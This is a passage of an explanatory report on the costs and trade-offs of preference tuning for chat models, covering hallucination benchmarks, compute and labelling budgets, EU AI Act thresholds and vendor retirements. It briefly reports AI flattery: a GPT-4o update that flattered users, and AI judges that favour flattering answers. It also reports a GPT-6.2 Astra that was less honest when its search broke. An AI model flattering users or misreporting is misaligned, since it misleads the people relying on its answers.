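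Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in the current results from Artificial Analysis, at 79%, so it gets at most 21% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium reasoning setting, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which means that Carbon gets no more than about 2.3% of all questions wrong. People who can check the answers may well prefer Fable 5.2, but Carbon looks safer for those who can't.

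A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

The two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% and 11%, probably come from different reasoning settings. If so, a setting that customers can change affects this rate more than many new releases do.

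The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 33, although Artificial Analysis found that the two models had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%. Wrong answers must therefore have fallen by roughly half, replaced by abstentions or partial answers. The change seems to be in when the model answers rather than in its knowledge. Tuning could produce such a change, but so could a system prompt or more reasoning before each answer, and the scores don't show which was responsible.

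Models have improved on tests, but more of their errors are turning up in real use. Voss cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 over a filing with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The tracker's count depends on how many lawyers use AI, how many check its work and how many get caught, so it can rise while the error rate falls.

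### Right once, or right every time

In most tests, a model answers each question only once, so the results don't show how often it would fail if people kept asking. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time.

A company that handles the same questions from thousands of customers needs to know what share of those questions the model answers correctly on every attempt. Testing each question once can't show this. Preference tuning may affect consistency, since it tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, but the model can also become consistently wrong.

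### A comparison that would settle the question

To measure what human rankings contribute, a vendor would have to train several versions of one assistant from the same base model, with the same supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the assistant with and without rankings would be a start. But modern training also includes rewards for correctness, and rankings could have a different effect when those are present. The vendor therefore needs four versions. With invented numbers, the wrong answers per 100 questions might look like this:

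| | Without fact-based rewards | With fact-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without human rankings | 40 | 18 |
| With human rankings | 35 | 21 |

In this example, rankings remove five errors when they are the only reward and add three when the model also learns from fact checks. A vendor that published only the left-hand column would conclude that rankings help, even though they make its product worse. The GPT-4o update shows that this can happen, because OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own.

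All four versions should have the same system prompt, reasoning setting and amount of training, and the vendor should test each with and without search. It should also train each version more than once to measure how much results vary by chance. The questions should be new and not chosen because an earlier model failed on them. For short questions, the vendor should publish the shares each version got right, got wrong and left unanswered over repeated tries. For long answers, it should publish the numbers of true and false claims. Testing the base and SFT models on the same questions would show what the earlier training stages had already done.

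This would be expensive for the largest models, but less expensive than it sounds. OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments to its training separately before combining them, so some of the necessary versions may already exist. A vendor could also run the comparison in ordinary use by giving the four versions to small random groups of users. It could then pay people who have enough time and access to sources to check a sample of the answers.

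## What preference tuning costs an organisation that starts from someone else's model

An organisation that deploys a chat model but did not train its base model (an adopter) can tune the model again on its own preferences if it has access to the parameters or its vendor offers tuning as a service. Computing costs little for a model of moderate size. Most of the money goes on human judgements, staff and testing, and an adopter that only wants fewer false answers can often get them for less money in other ways.

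### What InstructGPT took

InstructGPT is an old case, but OpenAI documented it well. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

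The team measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second, so the 60 that RLHF took come to 60 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 5.2 × 10^21 operations. A modern chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 3,600 hours for that. The last column uses a recent rental price of $2.74 an hour:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Chip-hours | Cost today |
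|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the base model | 3,640 | 218,400 | $598,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 294 | $800 |
| RLHF | 60 | 3,600 | $9,900 |

The two tuning stages together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that tuning is cheap relative to base training, even counting the data and the experimental runs. That comparison was useful for OpenAI, which had paid for both, but an organisation that downloads a free base model pays only for the tuning.

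The estimate of 3,600 hours is also optimistic, because the model has to write answers during RLHF, and writing uses a chip less efficiently than training does. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post that prices the tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, assumes about 1.36 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, InstructGPT's RLHF would take about 10,600 hours and cost $29,000.

### The price of a chip-hour

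The $2.74 is the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022 and still in heavy use. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) took it from an index of completed rentals on October 16, 2026. Advertised prices that week had a median of $3.53. Large cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists reserved capacity at Amazon for $5.97. At that rate, InstructGPT's 3,600 hours would cost about $21,500.

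Prices have fallen a long way since the first rush for these chips. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, and stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. But chips can still be hard to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that half the providers asked about a cluster of 64 chips had sold out. An adopter tuning a small model needs only a few chips, but some of the larger providers had stopped renting out single servers.

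A rule of thumb gives the computing for other projects. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces

*The Economics of Alignment* gives the example of training a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,830 texts of 4,096 tokens each. This takes 8.3 × 10^18 operations, or 17 hours on one chip, and costs $43 at the post's price of $2.50 an hour.

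The same rule can price a pass through some well-known open datasets for supervised fine-tuning. The sizes are approximate and come from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The costs assume an 8-billion-parameter model, the blog post's slower chip speed and $2.74 an hour:

| Dataset | Word-pieces | Chip-hours | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 10 million | 1 | $3 |
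| Tülu 3 (2024) | 500 million | 49 | $135 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 10 billion | 983 | $2,700 |

Datasets grew a thousandfold in about two years, and a pass through the largest still costs less than a week of an engineer's time.

### Fitting the models in memory

The number of chips an adopter must rent at the same time depends on how much memory training needs. Common training software needs about 16 bytes for every parameter it changes. Two bytes hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, the direction in which to change it. Four more hold a more precise copy of the parameter, so that tiny changes aren't lost in rounding. The last eight hold two running averages of past gradients, which the training algorithm uses to choose the size of each step. A frozen parameter, one that training doesn't change, needs only 2 bytes.

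The classic form of RLHF keeps four models in memory. Two are trained together. The policy is the chat model itself, and the value model makes learning steadier by predicting an answer's score while the policy is still generating it. The other two are frozen. The reference is a copy of the starting model, used to measure how far the policy has drifted, and the reward model scores answers. If all four have 8 billion parameters, the trained models take 256 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and the frozen ones take 32 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

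| Method, for an 8-billion-parameter model | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with four models | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |
| RLHF with GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | Small adapters | One shared copy | About 17 GB |

GRPO needs no value model, and DPO does without the reward model as well.

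LoRA saves the most memory, because it trains only small extra matrices, called adapters. With 40 million adapter parameters, the trained part takes 0.64 GB. Switching the adapters off restores the starting model, so one 16 GB copy serves as both policy and reference.

None of these figures includes activations, the intermediate results a model stores while processing text. Activations grow with text length and batch size, and can add tens of gigabytes. An H100 usually has 80 GB, so four-model RLHF needs at least four chips and in practice more, while DPO with LoRA normally fits on one. LoRA limits how much tuning can change the model, so it may not be enough for a large change in behaviour. That limit can also be an advantage. When Zhu, Xu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, LoRA damaged calibration less than full fine-tuning did.

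The four models can differ in size. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters for all its InstructGPT models, partly to save computing and partly because training reward models with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it was the same size. By the arithmetic above, using these smaller models would cut the memory for the largest InstructGPT from 6,300 GB to about 3,260 GB.

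### What a judgement costs

Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes at more than $10 per prompt. A judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

At $1 each, InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would cost $33,000. The real price would be higher, because ranking up to nine answers takes longer than choosing between two. Written demonstrations cost more than rankings. At a modest $10 each, the 13,000 demonstrations would bring the total to $163,000, about 15 times the computing cost of both tuning stages.

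OpenAI saved on labelling costs in two ways that an adopter could copy. First, it had contractors rank several answers at once, which turned 33,000 prompts into between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The pairs were therefore much less useful than the same number of separate comparisons. Second, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, which left it with little means of spotting a careless or unusual judgement.

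The price of a label also determines how long the rater can spend on it. If an expert costs $60 an hour, $1 buys one minute and $10 buys ten. The crowdworkers who missed most factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study typically spent under three minutes on each pair of answers. An organisation that wants its rankings to reward true answers therefore has to budget for more than the lowest market price, because raters need time to look things up.

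Estimates are far higher for harder work. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* assumes $100 for each expert-labelled example and applies this rate to two open projects that published their computing costs. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which would be worth about $60,000. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples, which would have cost $14 million if people had labelled them all.

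The $100 is a guess, but even at $10, labels would cost more than computing in both projects. A bigger difficulty is that both projects trained on problems with checkable answers, and writing such a problem with its solution takes much longer than picking the better of two replies. Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the computing cost of that year's leading models. That ratio is probably too high for any one project, because it includes all the labelling companies' sales but only the final training run of a handful of models.

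### Why newcomers skip human labels

The cost of buying human preference data goes beyond the price per item. Lambert describes a small contract with a labelling company as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. The buyer will probably throw away much of the early data while both sides correct the instructions. Labelling companies favour well-known customers and large budgets, so a little-known organisation may wait a long time for a small order. Even Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 stages rather than all at once.

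The comparisons should also come from the model the adopter will tune, or a close relative. Models behave differently, so rankings of another model's answers may give little information about the mistakes this one makes. An adopter therefore can't expect the full benefit from a dataset bought from somebody else, and its own labels become less useful when it moves to a new model.

Staff have to build most of the training setup before the first batch of preference data arrives. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture from his course, that even simple preference data has to fit into a robust existing training recipe. A buyer hopes to see its model improving by the fourth or fifth week. A first-time team may see little gain and then spend the last weeks collecting labels for answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks that few organisations can make full use of such data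 and that developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on it.

AI judgements avoid nearly all of this. The preference stage of OLMo 3's chat version used about 260,000 pairs. Judging that many would cost $2,600 with AI at a cent per judgement, and at least $260,000 with people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. If an AI judge prefers flattering answers in 80% of pairs, training on another 100,000 pairs will only strengthen that preference in the model. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and add people later if the project grows.

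Combining human and AI feedback can cost much less than using experts alone. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes having a model label most of the data and sending people the cases it finds hard, which are often the ones that matter most for a specialised task. If experts at $10 per comparison handled a tenth of 12,500 comparisons and an AI judge handled the rest, the bill would be about $12,600, compared with $125,000 if experts handled them all. Privacy rules may leave an adopter's own experts as its only source of human labels because, according to the same paper, a company that sells fine-tuning often can't see all of a customer's data. Those experts' time is expensive even if the adopter isn't billed separately for it.

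### Testing for what the tuning broke

An organisation that adopts a tuned model needs to know what the tuning made worse as well as what it improved. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on French-to-English translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, even though its training included ordinary text prediction to limit the damage from RLHF.

One alternative is a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model. In OpenAI's experiments, this greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. The repair that worked best used text from GPT-3's training data. Few adopters have the text their base model learned from, so they would have to substitute similar text and check whether it works as well.

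Public benchmarks cost almost nothing to run, but they may not cover the adopter's work. Tülu 2 did worse on a multilingual test after DPO, and an adopter with customers in Portugal would have missed this by testing only in English. Questions drawn from the adopter's own work are better, but somebody has to write them and verify the answers.

Detecting a change in a model's error rate takes many questions. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way on a test with 100 questions, and 2.5 points on one with 1,000. A small test could easily miss a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%, or show one that hadn't happened. Giving both versions of the model the same questions helps, because luck in the choice of questions then affects both.

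Measuring calibration takes still more data. With 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten confidence bins, each bin has only 100, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show an expected calibration error of around 3 percentage points by chance. An adopter that plans to correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling also needs separate sets of questions for choosing the temperature and checking the result.

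### A sample budget

Suppose an insurance company wants to tune an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters to answer its customers' questions. These are the assumptions:

- It uses DPO. It pays for 12,500 comparisons and keeps 10,000, because the early ones turn out badly.
- Each answer with its prompt has 1,000 word-pieces, and each run makes three passes through the data. Counting the frozen reference, a run takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or eight chip-hours at the slower speed.
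- The team makes 50 trial runs and spends as many hours again on generating answers and running tests, so it rents about 800 chip-hours at $2.74.
- Two engineers work for three months, at $15,000 a month each including overheads.
- Experts write and verify 1,000 test questions at $20 each. They then mark the answers from three set-ups at $10 an answer: the original model, the tuned model, and the original model with a search tool.

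The only thing that varies between the columns is who compares the answers:

| Item | Experts, $10 each | Ordinary raters, $1 each | AI judge, 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | $125,000 | $12,500 | $125 |
| Computing | $2,200 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Staff | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Evaluation | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $267,200 | $154,700 | $142,325 |

Labels are the largest cost if experts supply them, at 47% of the total. Otherwise, the largest cost is staff. Replacing ordinary raters with an AI judge cuts the price of each label a hundredfold but reduces the total by only 8%, so price is a poor reason for choosing between them in a project this small, though it would be a good reason in one with 260,000 comparisons.

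Computing accounts for less than 2% of the total cost in every column, and would stay under 4% at Amazon's price. Computing for a model with 70 billion parameters would cost nearly nine times as much, about $19,000, which is noticeable but well below the cost of staff.

The staff figure is the least certain. Two engineers who have done this before might finish in a month, while two who haven't could spend all three months building the training pipeline. The budget covers only one round of tuning. When the company moves to a newer base model, it will need new comparisons, though it can keep most of its test questions.

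### When European law treats the adopter as the model's provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats an adopter that tunes somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

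Under the Commission's indicative test, the adopter counts as the provider if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training. InstructGPT's tuning used about a nineteenth of that threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion word-pieces would have taken about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^23. The 50 trial runs in the sample budget total 1.9 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

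Some adopters can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. For them, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. A determined adopter could reach the lower threshold with $63,000 to $187,000 of rented computing, depending on how efficiently the chips run. The sample project would still use less than 1/170 of the operations needed to reach it.

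An adopter that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version of a model with systemic risk takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission and assessing and reducing the risks.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, but the guidelines call it indicative, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, treats significant change as the core test. A modification that used little compute but gave a model a dangerous new ability might therefore count. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

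An adopter can count as a model's provider without tuning or otherwise changing it. This happens if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the adopter builds the model into a system that it offers there. The adopter may also have separate duties as the provider of the finished system.

### Cheaper ways to reduce false answers

Without changing the model, an adopter can give it trusted documents to answer from (called retrieval), have it answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, or check the claims in an answer before showing it to the user.

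Retrieval by itself may not stop a model from guessing or reduce its wrong answers. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the original Llama model with retrieval gave about six more right answers per 100 questions, but also one more wrong one. It abstained about half as often, and many of its extra attempts failed. The questions were hard, and some needed facts from several documents, so an insurance company searching its own policies would probably do better. In FLAME's pilot study, by contrast, retrieval made a base model's biographies much more accurate.

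In Wei and colleagues' tests, RLHF helped somewhat when the model was given documents but did harm when it wasn't, possibly because a reward model can compare an answer with a supplied text. People can also check an answer much faster against a document in front of them than against the whole web. An organisation that plans to use both retrieval and RLHF should therefore set up retrieval before it pays for rankings.

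Thresholds reduce wrong answers more directly. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 abstain when its two answers to a question disagreed. Judging from their published scores, this cut wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100 questions and right answers by 7. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it also works with hosted models. It fails when the model gives the same wrong answer both times, which preference tuning may make more common.

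Claim checking suits long answers, where abstaining would waste a lot of good text. As an invented example, suppose an answer contains 15 true claims and 5 false ones. A checker that removes 4 of the false claims and mistakenly removes 1 true one raises the share that are true from 75% to 93%. The best recent evidence is indirect, because it comes from training a model rather than filtering its finished answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, training against an automatic web check greatly reduced the share of wrong claims in one model's long answers. So such a check can find enough real errors to be useful, though a filter might do better or worse than training. Claim checking will be weakest on topics the trusted documents don't cover.

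These methods cost something on every question, whereas tuning costs most at the start. The following figures assume 100,000 questions a month and a cent for each short request to a model:

| Method | Assumptions | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Asking every question twice | One extra request | $12,000 |
| Checking whole answers | 2 cents each, because the request includes documents | $24,000 |
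| Retrieval | 1 cent for longer prompts, and half of one employee's time to maintain the documents | $102,000 |
| Checking claims one by one | 20 claims per answer, 1 cent each | $240,000 |
| Preference tuning | The sample budget, once | $142,000–267,000 |

The table shows a low cost for asking twice, but it leaves out the cost of handling questions on which the model abstains. If 5% of questions go to staff at $5 each, that adds $300,000 a year, more than any other entry in the table. This cost applies to adopters that owe every customer an answer, not to those whose users can look elsewhere. At this volume, checking claims one by one can cost as much as tuning because long answers contain many claims. Checking the whole answer in one request is far cheaper, but it is useful only if it catches enough errors.

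### When tuning is worth its price

Preference tuning makes most sense for qualities that people recognise but can't easily write down as rules. An insurer may want its assistant to sound patient, give the right amount of detail and pass customers to a person at the right time. These preferences aren't in any document, and a fact-checker can't score them. The insurer should try written instructions in the prompt first, since they cost almost nothing, and a few hundred comparisons will show whether they are enough.

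Preference tuning can also pay for itself when a small tuned model replaces a large one. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Today's adopters should expect a smaller gain, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and most open-weight chat models have been trained extensively to do so. But if tuning lets an adopter switch to a model that costs 2 cents less per request, the $142,000 project pays for itself after about 7 million requests. That would take less than four months at 2 million requests a month, but nearly six years at 100,000 a month, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

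If cheaper methods haven't reduced false statements, an adopter with that aim should pay for factuality labels before more preference labels. Chaduvula and colleagues found that factuality labels lowered the hallucination rate in most of the models where ordinary DPO raised it. An AI model produced their labels by judging the answers in about 80,000 pairs. At a cent per answer, that would cost at most $1,600, a small addition to any of the budgets above. The insurer's experts could then check a sample of the labels, particularly on questions where a wrong answer would cost a customer money.

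## What it means to depend on a vendor's tuning

An adopter that builds on a vendor's chat model depends on the vendor for continuity (whether the model stays available) and stability (whether it keeps behaving the same way). It also depends on the vendor for visibility (whether the adopter can find out what the vendor told its raters and read the probabilities behind an answer) and portability (whether tuning the adopter has paid for survives a change of model).

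From December 1, 2026, Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges the newer model's price, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates. Applications built on the old model keep running, but their users get responses from a different model with different tuning.

### How OpenAI closed its tuning service

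OpenAI used to let any customer upload examples and get a tuned version of one of its models, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The service offered supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning against a grader. OpenAI began closing it in May 2026:

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Training for organisations that have never tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Training for organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
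| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older base models |
| December 15, 2026 | All new training |
| January 14, 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini models |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page originally gave January 6, 2027 as the end of all new training. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) quotes a later notice that brought the date forward. In mid-November, OpenAI still listed January 6, so customers seem to have had less than a month's warning. Anyone who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the deadline will be able to use the tuned model for about 30 days.

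After that, customers will have no OpenAI model to retrain on, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out. OpenAI recommends newer models as replacements but doesn't offer self-serve tuning for them. Some customers may be able to keep an old model by buying dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

OpenAI's wording made planning harder. OpenAI promised to keep tuned models running until it "deprecated" their base models, but it defines deprecation as the announcement of a retirement, and the tuned models kept working until the later shutdown date. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) also found an old sentence on the page that exempted tuned models from retirement. The exemption applied only to changes announced in 2023 and 2024, but a worried customer could easily have taken it as reassurance.

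OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses therefore needed tuning. This was a quick change of mind from 2025, when OpenAI's guide for businesses compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a tuned one to a tailored suit.

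Some developers outside OpenAI agreed with the decision. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with improving prompts, tools and quality control. According to Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

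Customers on OpenAI's developer forum objected to the closure of its fine-tuning service. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money and computing put into a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another complained that API prices had risen sharply in 2026. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who had tuned GPT-4.1 to play characters wrote that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality. The customer who started *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* felt that the closure hurt the main appeal of using OpenAI.

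OpenAI's argument is convincing for formats and instructions, which a newer model can often follow from a prompt alone, but less so for tone and personality, which people often can't describe well enough in a prompt. The complaint about prices is weaker now that GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, costs less per word-piece than either. But by default Luna reasons before it answers, and the extra text can raise the bill. Both sides have only anecdotal evidence of how many customers still need tuning, and forum threads mostly attract people who are losing something.

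OpenAI also retired Evals, its platform for testing models on a customer's own questions. Existing tests became read-only on October 31, and OpenAI scheduled the platform to close on November 30. It had announced the retirement in June, but customers only learned on October 14 that they would lose GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They had 17 days to compare replacements on Evals before they had to rebuild their tests elsewhere.

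### How long a model lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It can retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI makes an exception to these periods for safety or compliance concerns. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Digital Matters found no reason given in the announcement. oaoage lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two months' notice.

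The table below measures each model's life from the date in its full name to its shutdown:

| Model | Life | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 12 months | 6 months |

The newer models in the table were retired sooner after release, but that doesn't prove vendors are retiring models faster, because a model released in 2026 can only appear in a list of retirements if it was retired quickly. The table does show that an adopter can't count on keeping a model for two years.

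Recommended replacements can be short-lived too. OpenAI advised users of tuned GPT-4.1 nano models to move to GPT-5.4 nano by October 23, 2026. Three weeks before that deadline, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano on April 1, 2027. An organisation that followed the advice would have to test and switch to a new model twice in less than six months.

Governments can also interrupt access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers the episode, along with OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A product that ran only on one of the Anthropic models would have been down for 19 days. No vendor can promise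 to keep a model running against a government order, so an adopter that can't tolerate such an outage needs a second model it has already tested.

User complaints sometimes delay a model's retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). Developers kept access for another 11 months, so a model's removal from the vendor's own app doesn't mean developers are about to lose it too.

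### Changes in behaviour

A vendor can change a model's answers without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

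Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed both measures in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic. The programming test failed even correct code if it had formatting marks around it, which the June version had started to add.

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of composite numbers. GPT-4's March version scored 84% and its June version 51%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on this task therefore did fall, but by much less than it first seemed. Without the formatting marks, the June version's code did better than the March version's.

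The dispute over whether GPT-4's code had improved has limited importance for an adopter, because software that passed the code straight to another program would have failed in June either way. The study compared two dated versions, so it doesn't show that either of them changed after release. An adopter could have avoided the problem for a time by requesting the March version by its full name.

The models behind undated names still change often. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced the name "chat-latest" for whichever model ChatGPT uses by default. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it in June, August and October, so the name had pointed to four versions in under five months. OpenAI recommends its fixed models for products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, shows why an adopter might not want every change immediately.

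A fixed model name is safer, but the model behind it can still change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. It advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. The fix improved results, but it made figures from release-day tests of either model out of date.

The largest changes come when a vendor retires a model and the adopter has to switch. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna can slow an application down or break tool calls in older software. In guidance summarised by news.baeke.info (2026), Microsoft warns that a new model can silently change the format of answers and that tests before launch can miss problems. It recommends sending a small share of real traffic to the new model first. In Microsoft's worked example, the adopter keeps two models for different jobs.

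Newer versions can also be less honest in particular situations, as GPT-6.2 Astra was when its search tool was broken. An organisation whose product relies on search would want to know this before switching, even if the new model did better on most other tests.

### What the adopter can see

OpenAI published its instructions to raters for InstructGPT, so a customer could learn that raters had put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and could watch for confident answers to questions the model should have declined. But OpenAI withheld the training method for GPT-4. Vendors publish rules for how their models should behave, but those rules don't show how raters chose between, say, a helpful guess and an honest "I don't know".

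A company that adopts a model can find out some of this by testing. It could ask the model 100 questions about the company's own products and 100 about products that don't exist, then count the refusals in each group. This would show how readily the model guesses, whatever the raters' instructions were. It wouldn't show whether the cause was the rankings, a reward for correct answers or the system prompt.

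Vendors don't provide probabilities for some models. OpenAI, for example, withholds them for GPT-6 Astra and doesn't let customers set the model's temperature. Customers therefore can't use temperature scaling or a rule that sends answers below a certain probability to a person. An adopter that uses such a rule with an older model would have to replace the rule when moving to Astra.

An organisation could estimate the model's confidence by asking each question several times and measuring the share of answers that agree. Asking ten times costs ten times as much as asking once. If the model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, the estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish 70% from 90% on a single question. Using forty samples would halve the error but cost four times as much as using ten. Asking the model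 to state its confidence is much cheaper, but tuned models tend to overstate it.

### Whether the adopter's own tuning survives

OpenAI's customers can't download the models they have tuned, so they lose those models when OpenAI shuts them down. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, lets customers copy a tuned model between regions and subscriptions, but only within a single tenant (one organisation's account). This protects customers against problems in one region but doesn't let them take the model to another vendor.

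The same thing happened on a smaller scale in January 2024, when OpenAI closed its first tuning service. An older copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* said customers would lose access to the models they had tuned and have to tune new ones. At that time, OpenAI did have newer models they could tune.

Even an organisation that downloaded a model could not move all of its tuning to another one. A LoRA adapter, for example, works only with the model it was trained on. Test questions, written instructions for raters and example answers transfer well, but preference pairs less so, because they compare the old model's answers.

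The monthly cost of tuning therefore depends heavily on how long the model lasts. A $155,000 project, roughly the earlier estimate with ordinary raters, works out at $8,600 a month if the tuned model lasts 18 months and $25,800 if it lasts six.

An adopter can keep some of the tuned model's behaviour by collecting the model's answers before the vendor retires it and using them for supervised fine-tuning of another model. This also copies the old model's errors. If the answers contain facts that the new model never learned, the training may teach it to make up facts, as the experiments on unfamiliar facts suggest. The method is therefore safer for tone and format than for knowledge. Vendors often restrict the use of their models' answers to train other models, so the adopter would also need to check its contract.

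### Tuning services that remain

Microsoft supports tuned OpenAI models for longer than OpenAI does. The dates below are from a schedule that Microsoft published in mid-2026, and the methods are from its Microsoft documentation:

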